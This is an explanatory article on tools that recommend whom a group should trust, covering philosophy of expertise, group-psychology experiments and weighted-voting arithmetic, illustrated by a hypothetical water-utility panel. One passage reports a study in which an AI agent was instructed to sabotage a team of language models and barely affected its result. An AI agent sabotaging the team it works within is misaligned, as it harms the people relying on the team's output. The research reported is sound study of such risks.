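# AI systems that recommend whom a group should trust or defer to

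## What these systems do and why groups want them

Some computer systems rank people by how much others should trust them. A question-and-answer forum computes points for its members, a workplace tool infers which employee knows a subject, a chatbot names specialists on request, and a fact-checking scheme on a social network determines whose ratings count. These systems range from a few lines of arithmetic to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Groups have always had to work out whom to listen to, and they have mostly relied on gossip, diplomas and guesswork.

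A hypothetical panel of five people at a regional water utility meets twice a week to look at early sensor readings from a reservoir and decide whether to warn the public off the water. A laboratory test later settles whether the water was safe, but it takes two days and the panel cannot wait that long. Viktor, the head of operations, has worked there for twenty-six years and usually speaks first. Marta, a microbiologist who joined last spring, says little and has been right more often than anyone else, though nobody has kept count. Joan writes most of the utility's reports on water quality, and Samir maintains the sensors. Lena handles the press and knows no microbiology. This morning Viktor and Joan call the water safe, Marta and Samir call it unsafe, and Lena has to break the tie.

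### The layperson's difficulty

Lena seems to need the microbiology she lacks to judge Marta and Viktor on a question of microbiology. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the classic account of this problem in *Experts* (2001). He traces it back to Plato, in whose work Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Marta can check what Samir says against her own knowledge, but Lena has no opinions of her own about the bacteria, or none she would rely on. Much of what the two sides say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she has no way to tell whether it is true.

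Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a person in her position might still use. She can watch whether one side of the argument keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered, which is some sign of superior knowledge, though a practised debater can give the same impression. She can count how many other experts agree with each side. She can ask people who are good at appraising experts ("meta-experts"); Goldman counts a degree or licence as such an appraisal. She can look for interests that might bias an expert's judgment; Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Finally, she can look at track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence.

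Counting heads is trickier than it looks. In probabilistic terms, Viktor's saying "safe" should move Lena by a ratio: the chance that he says it when the water is safe, divided by the chance that he says it when the water is unsafe. Joan's agreement multiplies that ratio by a second one:

(chance that Joan agrees with Viktor when the water is safe) ÷ (chance that Joan agrees with Viktor when it is unsafe)

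Suppose Viktor says "safe" 80% of the time when the water is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. His saying "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning he is four times as likely to say it when the water is safe. If Joan agrees with him nine times in ten whether or not the water is safe, her agreement has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, and the two reports together are no stronger evidence than Viktor's alone. If she reads the data for herself and is as accurate as he is, her ratio is also 4, and the combined ratio is 16. Goldman calls the Joan of the first case a "non-discriminating reflector". She may sometimes disagree with Viktor, but her agreement adds no evidence if it is no more likely when he is right than when he is wrong. Software that adds up endorsements has the same problem, since a thousand endorsements may trace back to one opinion.

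Lena can sometimes check someone's past answers in a field she doesn't understand because, Goldman argues, a question that only experts can answer at one time may be one that anyone can answer later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, only a microbiologist has much idea on Monday whether the reservoir's water is safe, but anybody can read the laboratory's result on Wednesday. If Lena had recorded each Monday's opinions and each Wednesday's results, she could have learned that Marta was the best judge on the panel without learning any microbiology. Marta could then vouch for others, and Lena would have some reason to believe her.

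Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use these five kinds of evidence and are right to, but argues that novices can't apply them well enough to work out which experts to trust. Scientists properly rely on one another, so it takes inside knowledge of a field to tell when their agreement is too dependent to count as evidence. Asking a meta-expert only raises the question of which meta-expert to trust. Even track records can mislead. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy adds that by the time a track record is plain to everyone, the dispute is usually over. On this view, the five criteria mostly extend trust from people one already trusts to new ones, which helps those who trusted the right people to begin with.

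The objection seems strong for the cases Levy has in mind, such as public quarrels over climate change or lockdowns. It is much weaker at the water utility, because the laboratory reports twice a week and its results don't depend on anybody's standing. Those results are what engineers call ground truth, meaning the correct answer, established independently of the people whom a system scores. A ranking system with access to ground truth can do what Lena's notebook would have done, but one without it has to rely on the kinds of evidence that Levy doubts a novice can interpret, and it is not obvious that software interprets them better.

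### Expertise, credibility and status

Expertise is the ability to judge or perform correctly in a given domain, whether or not others notice it. Marta has the most expertise on the panel. Credibility is how much others believe a person, and Joan has the most because her colleagues have been reading her good reports for years. Goldman makes the same distinction between objective experts and "reputational" experts, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are.

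Status is a person's standing in a group, shown by how much others listen and yield to them. Viktor has status, and it can survive a loss of credibility. Samir may privately think that Viktor misreads the sensors and still fall silent when Viktor speaks. Deference goes further than falling silent, because it means adopting another person's judgment in place of one's own. Lena would defer to Viktor if she voted with him and came away believing that the water was safe. Deferring to Marta would probably have served her better, but nothing in the room shows her that.

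Suppose the utility buys an AI system to read the sensors and asks the panel to mark its warnings as right or wrong before the laboratory results arrive. Those marks are an oversight signal, which means human judgments used to train, correct or check an AI system. If the others follow Viktor's marks, his mistakes will be passed on to the system as if they were the judgment of five people.

Most chatbots are trained on human judgments through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text. They ask people, called raters, to compare two or more of its answers to the same request and choose the better one. They use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher with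 the reward model. The raters' preferences therefore shape answers to requests that no rater saw. The procedure cannot distinguish a correct preference from a confident mistake that most raters share, so it matters who the raters are and how much weight each one gets.

### From evidence to score to behaviour

Most software that ranks people follows the same steps. It turns evidence about people into reputation scores, which are numbers representing how far to trust each person. The operator may show the scores to everyone or use them privately as weights, which determine how much each person's judgment influences a combined result. People then change whom they consult, and their changed behaviour provides new evidence for the next round of scoring.

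These systems use three main kinds of evidence. Past judgments are what each person said, compared with what turned out to be true. Other people's votes are the ratings and endorsements that group members give one another. Documents and activity are records of work, such as reports and emails, that software uses to estimate what a person knows. On the water panel, past judgments would probably put Marta first, votes would put Viktor first, and documents would put Joan first. A manager who saw only the final ranking could not tell which kind of evidence had put someone at the top.

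Size is a large part of why organisations buy tools that identify who knows what. A group of five could keep track of this in a notebook, but a company with tens of thousands of employees can't. Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills* describes a feature of the company's office software that builds a profile of each person's skills from their role and work activity. Microsoft argues that profiles are incomplete and out of date when employees fill them in themselves. It explains that if someone writes a document on front-end development (building the part of a website that visitors see), the software might tag that person with web development or the name of a particular programming tool. The software typically refreshes its inferences every 30 days. Microsoft also cautions that the signals may not give a full picture of someone's skills or abilities. The software would have less to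 go on, for example, with someone who rarely writes anything down.

Objection, a company that Aron D'Souza launched in spring 2026 with Peter Thiel among its backers, went further and gave named individuals a public score. According to Salon (2026), anyone could file a complaint against a piece of journalism for a starting fee of $2,000, even if the piece wasn't about them. Investigators assembled a file, the journalist could respond, and a group of language models from several companies judged the story's factual claims. The verdict then fed into an "Honor Index", a number beside the journalist's name that the company marketed as a measure of integrity and track record. Tekendra Parmar (2026) reports in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that the site came down in late May, with a notice that the company was rebuilding it. The Honor Index looks like a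 track record in Goldman's sense, but it is built from language models' verdicts rather than independently tested results. It also isn't a fair sample of anyone's work, because paying complainants choose which stories are judged.

Other systems weight people's judgments without displaying a number. In Community Notes, the scheme on the social network X that attaches readers' corrections to posts, an algorithm determines which raters count. Hidden weighting changes what the group concludes, even though nobody has chosen to defer to anyone.

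The last step of the chain is a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes the data it later learns from. Suppose the utility's dashboard lists Viktor first for water quality. Staff start sending him their questions, he writes more answers, and colleagues thank him for them, so next month the software has more evidence in his favour. His score can rise this way even if his judgment hasn't improved.

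A computed ranking can also look more neutral than a manager's choice. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise* argues that reporters who avoid taking sides between experts still act as a "meta expert" when they decide whom to interview and whom to put first. The people who build a ranking make the same sort of choice when they decide what counts as evidence.

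### Deferring to an AI, and deferring to a person it recommends

If Lena asks a chatbot whether the water is safe and adopts its answer, she is deferring to an AI. She could instead ask it which of her colleagues to follow, get Marta's name, and adopt Marta's view. She would then be relying on Marta to judge whether the water is safe, and on the chatbot only to choose whom to follow.

Most philosophical writing on deference to AI concerns the first question. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange considers the view that a sufficiently reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument is that if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make the result worse. Lange objects that users can't easily see when such a system is failing, and that people who have dropped their own reasons have nothing left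 to check it with. Lange would instead count the output as one reason among the user's others. In practice, Lange would have users defer by default, but hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated error, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. In ordinary cases none of these applies, and the advice comes close to the view Lange rejects.

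Systems that recommend people are used to identify authorities, a separate problem that Lange sets aside. Such a system is in effect one of Goldman's meta-experts, and Levy's regress applies to it, so Lena now needs a reason to trust the system. The most promising reason is again a track record, this time of how often the people it named turned out to be right.

Engineers use "defer" for the reverse arrangement, in which the machine hands a case to a person. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, built a system that lists plausible labels for an image and picks the human expert who is best at telling those labels apart. In tests on two collections of images, their method cut the number of training labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3% while keeping its accuracy when data were scarce. The system chooses a person separately for each case, based on how well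 each expert labels images, which is a much narrower task than naming the person a group should trust on a subject such as water.

Some uses blur the line. Lena might paste the panel's whole discussion into a chatbot and ask for its best estimate of the bacteria count. She would get an answer about the water, but to produce it the model has to give each speaker some weight, and she never sees the weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) sets out a way to measure them. Its experiments show language models a workplace message thread in which four sources, among them a senior authority and an internal analyst, give conflicting estimates of a quantity such as customer retention or the prevalence of a disease. One source departs from the others, and the experimenters vary how that source's message is written. They then compute an index:

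(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (the odd source's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of zero means the model gave the others' average, and one means it adopted the odd source's figure. If the others average 40, the odd source gives 60 and the model answers 55, the index is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, so the model has in effect mostly deferred to the odd source on the user's behalf.

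A bad recommendation is also harder to catch than a bad answer. If the chatbot wrongly calls the water safe, Wednesday's laboratory result will show the error. But if it wrongly names Viktor as the person to follow, the result will often match his judgment, because he is right on most days. The panel would need a long record of both his judgments and Marta's to see what it had lost by listening to him.

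## How well groups recognise their own experts

A tool that tells a group whom to follow is worth having only if it picks better than the group would on its own. Psychologists use the term "expertise recognition" for how well a group identifies the members who know most about a task. They usually study it with problems that have a demonstrably correct answer, so that they can tell who the best member was.

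### Groups in the laboratory

Small groups can be good at recognising their own experts. In *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, Bonner (2000) gave three-person groups a code to crack in which letters stood for numbers. Members worked alone, then together twice, then alone again. Groups that received their members' scores from the first solo round judged who was good at the task about as well as groups that didn't. The best performer tended to have twice the influence of each of the other two members. The groups did as well as the best of three people working separately.

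Bonner also listed the conditions under which a group should be able to recognise its experts. The task has to be hard enough to distinguish better performers from worse ones, performance has to be consistent, and members have to be able to show one another that an answer is right. Members also need roughly equal status, some experience of the task and of each other, and information that reveals who is good at the task. The water panel fails to meet several of these conditions, because Viktor outranks the others, Marta can't demonstrate on Monday that she is right, and nobody has kept the scores.

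Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) ran an experiment with Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden sequence of colours from the feedback on each guess. Some three-person groups had accurate information about how well each member had played, and others had none. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that human groups match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is.

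Bonner's later work is less optimistic. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, write that groups typically aren't very good at identifying their experts, especially if they are new, have changing members or face an unfamiliar kind of problem. Coll, Bain and colleagues (2024), in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?*, report a follow-up experiment in which accurate performance feedback did help people identify expertise, although it had made no difference in the code-cracking groups. The most likely explanation is that people cracking a code together can watch each other reason, so they learned little new from the scores. If so, a ranking tool should help most where good judgment is hard to see in the discussion.

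### What people take for expertise

*Status cues and expertise assessment in groups*, by Bunderson and Barton, points out that expertise isn't visible, so group members infer it from things that are. Talking a lot is one such cue. In laboratory studies in the 1990s, Glenn Littlepage and colleagues found that talkativeness and confidence misled groups about who their experts were. But confidence can sometimes be a good guide. When experimenters gave only one member of a pair strong evidence about which face or shape was the right one, that person tended to suggest an answer first, and the pair did well to listen. Confidence is a useful cue when it comes from having better evidence, but not when it comes from temperament or rank, and other group members may not be able to tell the difference easily.

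The sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues developed status characteristics theory to explain why some members of a group with a shared task have more influence than others. According to the theory, when members differ on a visible trait that their culture associates with competence, such as sex, age or job title, they treat it as relevant to the task unless something shows that it isn't. They then expect better contributions from people with the favoured version of the trait, so they ask those people for their views sooner, let them speak for longer and give way to them more often. Members may do this without believing the stereotype themselves. If Samir assumes that everyone else will side with the senior man, he has a reason to act as though seniority mattered.

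In this theory, diffuse characteristics such as sex or ethnicity create expectations about general competence, while specific characteristics such as a degree in microbiology bear on a particular kind of task. Specific information can correct a diffuse impression, but doesn't always. Melissa Thomas-Hunt and Katherine Phillips (2004) found that women with relevant expertise had less influence than men with it, and that colleagues judged these women less expert than women without it. Groups with a male expert also outperformed groups with a female expert. On this evidence, Marta's degree might not offset Viktor's twenty-six years and his position.

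Bunderson (2003), in *Recognizing and utilizing expertise in work groups*, tested the theory outside the laboratory, among self-managing production teams at a large American technology company. In teams that had been together longer and shared decisions, task-relevant characteristics predicted whom members regarded as expert better than social categories did, while the reverse was true in newer, more centralised teams. Teams in which influence followed task-relevant characteristics also performed better. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Work groups perform best when expertise is judged from task-relevant cues*, Bunderson found that members gained influence only through a reputation for expertise or a formal leadership role, and that gender and education affected influence only by changing how expert a person seemed.

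Since Bunderson compared existing teams, the link with performance doesn't prove that better recognition caused better work. The cues counted as valid here, mainly education and experience, are also open to question. In *The effects of experience, expertise, reward power, and decision power in groups* (Bonner, Soderberg and colleagues, 2022), 360 participants made estimates alone and then face to face. Group decisions leaned towards any member whom the others believed to have relevant experience. Whether experienced people deserve that trust depends on the field.

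In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well groups recognise their own experts, using 123 working professionals in fields such as medicine, veterinary science and ecology. In six workshops of 13 to 25 people, participants briefly described their training and experience to one another. Each then privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer factual questions in their own field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed their estimates and answered again.

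The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, even though some workshops consisted mostly of strangers who had heard each person introduce themselves for only about a minute. Peers gave higher ratings to more experienced people. But the ratings were a poor guide to whose answers were most accurate. For the final answers, the correlation between peer rating and accuracy ranged from 0.47 in the expected direction to 0.12 in the opposite direction, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant.

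Burgman and colleagues fairly conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their data don't show that it is worthless. Five of the six final correlations were in the expected direction, although one of them was practically zero. With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and one workshop of that size just missed. Larger workshops with more questions might well have found a modest relationship. That would still be much weaker than the participants expected, and it weakens the case for one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the appraisals of meta-experts. The participants were specialists appraising others in their own field, and their agreement with one another was little indication of whether they were right.

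In every workshop but one, the average of the group's final answers was about as accurate as the person with the highest peer rating, or more accurate. This comparison slightly favours the group, because it uses the group's answers after discussion but the top-rated person's answers before it, and discussion improved accuracy in all six workshops. Each workshop had at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but peer ratings didn't reliably identify that person.

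### Learning who knows what

Groups that stay together can do better than this because they build up what the psychologist Daniel Wegner in 1985 called a transactive memory, which combines the knowledge each member holds with a shared knowledge of who knows what. Wegner first had couples in mind, where one partner might remember birthdays and the other bank details. Researchers later extended the idea to teams at work.

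A transactive memory forms in three stages. In encoding, members learn who knows about which subjects by talking to each other or watching each other work. In storage, they pass new information to whoever covers the subject, so that nobody has to remember everything. In retrieval, a member with a question works out whom to ask and asks them. The group then associates that person more strongly with the subject if the answer was useful, or revises its view of who knows what if the answer was wrong.

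Diane Liang and colleagues (1995) trained people to assemble radios. Groups whose members had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members had trained separately. A later experiment ruled out familiarity among members as the explanation, since a team-building exercise didn't help people who had trained apart.

Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky (2000) then gave group members written information about how skilled each of them was at the different parts of a task, before the group had worked together. This alone improved both the group's transactive memory and its performance. It is perhaps the most encouraging laboratory result for anyone building a tool that ranks people, because the written information provided some of the benefit of months of working together. However, the researchers had measured those skills directly, and a workplace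 tool generally has to infer them. *Communication networks and team performance* (2023) also concludes from the wider literature that groups identify expertise effectively when they have information about their members' relative competence.

People seem to use a track record when shown one. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, recruited 800 people online and put them in groups of ten. Participants judged whether a display had more blue or yellow dots. They did this alone for ten rounds. In each of the next forty, they made their own judgment and then picked a group member to copy, earning a bonus that depended partly on that person's accuracy. To help them choose, they saw a table showing how often others had copied each person so far and how many recent answers that person had got right without help. For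 some groups, the accuracy score covered only the latest answer, while for others it covered the last three, five or ten.

When the table covered one answer, participants gave popularity about 3.4 times as much weight as accuracy. With ten answers, they gave it 0.4 times as much. This is sensible if popularity carries information of its own, which it generally did. The people whom others copied most had been more accurate in every condition except the one with a single answer, where the evidence for a link was weak. So people rely on popularity mainly when they have little other information, which is also when popularity is least informative. A system that displayed longer records of correct answers could improve on this by giving people better evidence.

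Some misleading cues persist even as group members get to know each other better. Askarisichani, Huang and colleagues (2020) followed small groups as they worked through a series of problems, with feedback after each one. Members with more expertise gained influence, but so did those with more social confidence.

### Knowing the expert and not listening

A group can fail to benefit from its best member because it doesn't know who that person is, or because it knows but doesn't make use of them. Baumann and Bonner (2004) found that even when every member of a group had recognised who was best, the group deferred to that person only 62% of the time.

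Some of the other 38% may have been good judgment, since even the best member is sometimes wrong and the others may have noticed. But there is evidence that small groups tend to give each opinion the same weight despite differences in ability, which *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) calls the equality bias. Members also tend to match one another's displays of confidence, which makes those differences even harder to see. The review suggests that treating everyone alike may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a difficult decision. Either motive would be understandable for Lena, who has to keep working with Viktor.

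Telling people who the experts are can improve their private judgments without improving the group's decisions. In two experiments, groups discussed a murder mystery, and the experimenters led some groups to believe that the members holding the minority view were experts. Majority members in those groups later made more accurate private judgments than majority members in other groups, but the groups' announced decisions were no more accurate.

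It may matter how many members of a group know who its expert is. Baumann and Bonner had groups make a decision about a fictional company, gave one member more information than the rest, and varied how many members knew this in advance. Groups were much more thorough in discussing the facts that only one person held once a majority knew who the expert was. The weight they gave to those facts seemed to rise in two steps, first when one member knew and again when most did. The full paper, *Member Awareness of Expertise, Information Sharing, Information Weighting, and Group Decision Making*, states this last finding more cautiously, because several patterns fitted the weighting data. Still, if only Lena sees the tool's recommendation, the panel may discuss the reservoir much as before.

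A recommendation can also clash with the group's hierarchy. In experiments by Coll and colleagues, groups' decisions suffered when members learned how well each of them had performed and then saw the worst performer given the power to decide. Decisions did not suffer in the same way when the worst performer held power but nobody had seen the scores. In two further studies, people who knew of such a mismatch thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success. Coll and colleagues suggest that knowing about the mismatch is itself what harms the group's decisions.

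This is an objection to publishing rankings inside an organisation that does not intend to act on them. If a dashboard showed the panel that Viktor was its least accurate member, and Viktor still made the final decision, the panel might do worse than if it had never seen the dashboard. However, the experiments used temporary groups, and an established team might find a way to give the decision to someone else.

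### Teams of language models on the same tasks

Pappu and colleagues separated the two failures more cleanly than is usually possible with people, by using teams of AI agents, which here means language models that discuss a problem with one another. One of their tasks was a classic from human group research, in which a team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank fifteen items by their usefulness for survival. A team's error is the sum of the distances between its ranking and NASA's:

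error = sum over all items of |team's position for the item − NASA's position for it|

Each team had four agents, built on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item, which made it the expert. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final answers determined the team's ranking. Some teams learned which agent was the expert and others didn't.

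Comparing uninformed with informed teams shows how much error comes from not knowing who the expert is, and comparing informed teams with the expert working alone shows how much comes from not using what the expert knows. On the Moon task, the expert alone had an average error of about 15, while uninformed and informed teams both averaged about 25. Naming the expert therefore made no measurable difference, and practically all of the extra error came from failing to use the expert's knowledge. A similar task about surviving a fire on a yacht gave much the same result. On a third task, ranking candidates for student president, naming the expert cut the average error from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone averaged about 2.5.

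To test whether discussion itself added noise, Pappu and colleagues also ran teams in which all four agents had the expert's information. Those teams did about as well as a single expert, so discussion noise wasn't the problem. Weak instructions weren't the problem either, because informed teams were told to start from the expert's whole ranking and avoid compromise. The most effective prompt found by an automatic search described copying the expert exactly as the safest strategy. It reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

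The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because they compromised with their expert instead of deferring. In one exchange, the expert explained that a heating unit belonged low on the list because the team was on the sunlit side of the Moon and spacesuits regulate their own temperature. Another agent then proposed a position halfway between. On two of the three tasks, teams whose members proposed more of these compromises fell further behind their expert, while teams whose members deferred more did better. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the loss, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Among teams of two, four and eight, larger teams also did worse relative to their expert.

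The results differed on five sets of exam questions, for which Pappu and colleagues used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the expert was a model that had answered it correctly on its own, if there was one. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly.

| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
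|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that didn't know who the expert was fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the last column. Pappu and colleagues emphasise these figures, and in places they write as if the figures also applied to teams that did know. The informed teams fell 3.7% to 24.2% short. Naming the expert raised the score on four of the five sets, and on three of them it closed more than half of the gap. The informed teams also beat the best single model on those four sets, though on MATH-500 only by a point and a half, which could easily be chance.

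On the survival tasks, the main obstacle was using the expert, while on the exam questions finding the expert mattered at least as much. The exam results probably overstate how much a real recommendation would help, because the experimenters chose each question's expert by looking at the right answers, which no working tool can do. The SimpleQA prompt also told teams that the expert's first answer was known to be correct.

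The same habit of compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In a further test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, but the team's results barely suffered. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. This is plausible, because if four members average their views, each can move the result by only a quarter of the distance between their own view and the average of the other three. But the test involved only three runs per condition, and none of the teams contained an expert, so it doesn't show how much protection a team would lose by learning to defer.

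It is also unclear how far this applies to people. Pappu and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they say reliably match an expert once they know who it is. They did not test human teams themselves, and the 62% that Baumann and Bonner found in 2004 suggests a smaller contrast than Pappu and colleagues describe.

Correctly identifying a group's expert doesn't ensure that the group will follow them. Suppose a tool names the water panel's best judge nine times out of ten, and the panel follows whomever it names 62% of the time. The panel will then follow its best judge on the tool's advice in about 56% of cases (0.9 × 0.62). Making the tool perfect would raise that only to 62%, while persuading the panel to always follow the existing tool would raise it to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, however, the panel would rely entirely on the wrong person, with no other opinions to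 reduce the error. A compromise is to give the named person's opinion extra weight but still count the others. The right amount of extra weight depends on how much better that person is than the rest of the panel.

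## How much weight to give each person, and how to estimate it

For yes-or-no questions, economists have worked out exactly how much more weight a better judge deserves. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group whose members want the same outcome but differ in how well they can tell which of two options will bring it about. If they judge independently, and both answers are equally likely at the outset, the group makes the fewest mistakes by giving each member this weight:

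weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the member's accuracy (the share of such questions they get right), and log is the natural logarithm. The group adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total.

For someone whose accuracy p is the same whether or not the water is safe, p ÷ (1 − p) is the likelihood ratio that Lena could have used to weigh their opinion. Logarithms turn the multiplication of independent people's ratios into addition. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, because their "safe" is evidence that the water is unsafe. Weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. An accuracy of 60% gives a weight of 0.41, 85% gives 1.73 and 99% gives 4.60.

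### The panel's arithmetic

Suppose Marta is right 85% of the time and each of the other four is right 60% of the time. The four have a combined weight of 1.62, less than Marta's 1.73, so under this rule the panel follows her even when everyone else disagrees, and it is right 85% of the time.

A simple majority vote does worse. It gives the right answer if Marta is right and at least two of the others are too (0.85 × 0.821), or if she is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.15 × 0.475). These add up to about 77%. Following just one of the other four is right 60% of the time.

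Now suppose a tool names one person for the panel to follow, and names Marta with probability q. The panel will be right with probability 0.60 + 0.25q, which beats the majority vote only if the tool names Marta more than about 68% of the time (q > 0.676). Picking at random would name her 20% of the time.

The panel can lower that bar by giving the person the tool names three votes and everyone else one, so that the named person loses only if all four colleagues disagree. The panel would then be right 84.8% of the time if the tool named Marta and 66.8% if it named someone else. The tool would have to name Marta only 56% of the time for the panel to do better than it would with a plain vote. Deferring entirely to the person the tool names is better only if it names Marta more than about 97% of the time.

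These figures depend on the gap between Marta and her colleagues. If everyone's accuracy were between 65% and 71%, no two people could outweigh the other three, and the optimal rule would be a plain majority vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show how strongly the result depends on the best members. The optimal rule's chance of error falls roughly exponentially as this sum grows:

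sum over all members of (p − 0.5) × weight

Marta contributes 0.61 to the sum and each of her colleagues contributes 0.04, so about fifteen such colleagues would add as much as she does.

It is easy to relax the assumption that both answers are equally likely. If the water is safe nine days in ten, the panel should put log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, on the "safe" side before anyone speaks. Marta's "unsafe" would then no longer be enough alone, and she would need three of the other four to agree with her. But the rule minimises the number of mistakes, so it counts a missed contamination and a needless warning equally. A utility that thinks a missed contamination is ten times as bad should add log(10), or 2.30, to the "unsafe" side, which slightly more than cancels the 2.20 on the "safe" side.

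### Averaging a few good judges

When the answer is a number, such as a bacteria count, a group can average its members' estimates. Averaging helps because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the average of their estimates is more accurate than the better person's estimate alone, as long as the worse person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large as the better person's.

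In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick compared three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone, and averaging a few people with good records. They tested these on 40 sets of laboratory estimates, from nearly 1,400 participants, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each strategy's error as a percentage of the average individual's error, so lower is better. The small-crowd figures are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

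| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 63 | 79 |
| Best person on the last question | 88 | 85 |
| Best person on the record so far | 75 | 90 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the last question | 66 | 74 |
| Small crowd, chosen on the record so far | 58 | 76 |

Small crowds clearly beat the single best performer in both collections. Past records identify a group of good judges more reliably than the best judge, and one poor judge in a crowd of five does little harm to the crowd's accuracy. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters in a newspaper's survey for the second half of 2005, but he came 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year.

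The advantage over averaging everyone is much smaller. Some crowd sizes did better than others, but of the four small-crowd figures in the table, only the 74 is significantly better than the average of everyone. In an experiment with eleven economists' interest-rate forecasts, averaging all eleven gave an average error of 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for the previous period's top two and 0.47 for its top three. Most of the benefit comes from using several judges, and choosing them well adds a modest gain.

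People tend to underrate how much averaging reduces error. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee of five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Sixty-seven of them expected the averaged forecast to have an error of 30, which would be right only if none of the errors cancelled out. In the experiment with the eleven economists, students who could choose only between one economist and the average of all eleven picked a single economist 80% of the time. When they could also choose a subset, they chose a subset 59% of the time and a single economist only 13%. People would probably accept a tool that offered a short list instead of one name.

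Mannes, Soll and Larrick later published the idea under the name "select crowds". *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that averaging the ten forecasters with the best records over the previous five quarters beat averaging the whole panel, and that adding forecasters beyond those ten made the result worse. Soll says the method is meant for pools of perhaps 30 to 100 people.

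This method doesn't improve the accuracy of the water panel as described. A majority vote among Marta and any two colleagues is right 76.8% of the time, about the same as a vote among all five, because the two colleagues can outvote her. The method works best when several people are nearly as good as the best one. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach 90% by majority vote.

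### When people make the same mistakes

All of these gains rely on people making different mistakes. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) derives the log-odds weights under the same condition, that people err independently. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the rule.

Suppose Marta is right 80% of the time instead of 85%. Her weight drops to 1.39, so her four colleagues can now outweigh her if they all disagree with her. If the four judge independently, this helps, because four separate people rarely make the same mistake, and the panel is right 80.5% of the time. But suppose Joan, Samir and Lena simply repeat whatever Viktor says. Each still has an accuracy of 60% and a weight of 0.41, so the rule counts Viktor's opinion four times and overrules Marta whenever she disagrees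 with him. The panel is then right only 60% of the time, the same as Viktor alone, even though every accuracy that went into the rule was correct. The remedy is to count the four as one person, which requires knowing who copies whom.

Most groups fall somewhere between independence and copying. For numerical estimates whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a group of J people is worth:

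J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × r)

If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, five people are together only as informative as 1.7 independent ones, and no group, however large, is more informative than two. Experts who trained at the same place or read the same reports may well have errors this correlated, so a short list of people from different backgrounds can be more useful than a list of only those with the highest individual scores.

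### Learning from a track record

Nobody on the panel knows these accuracies, so someone has to estimate them. If the panel could learn the correct answers, it could track each person's record in a notebook, as Lena never did, and follow whoever had the best record so far.

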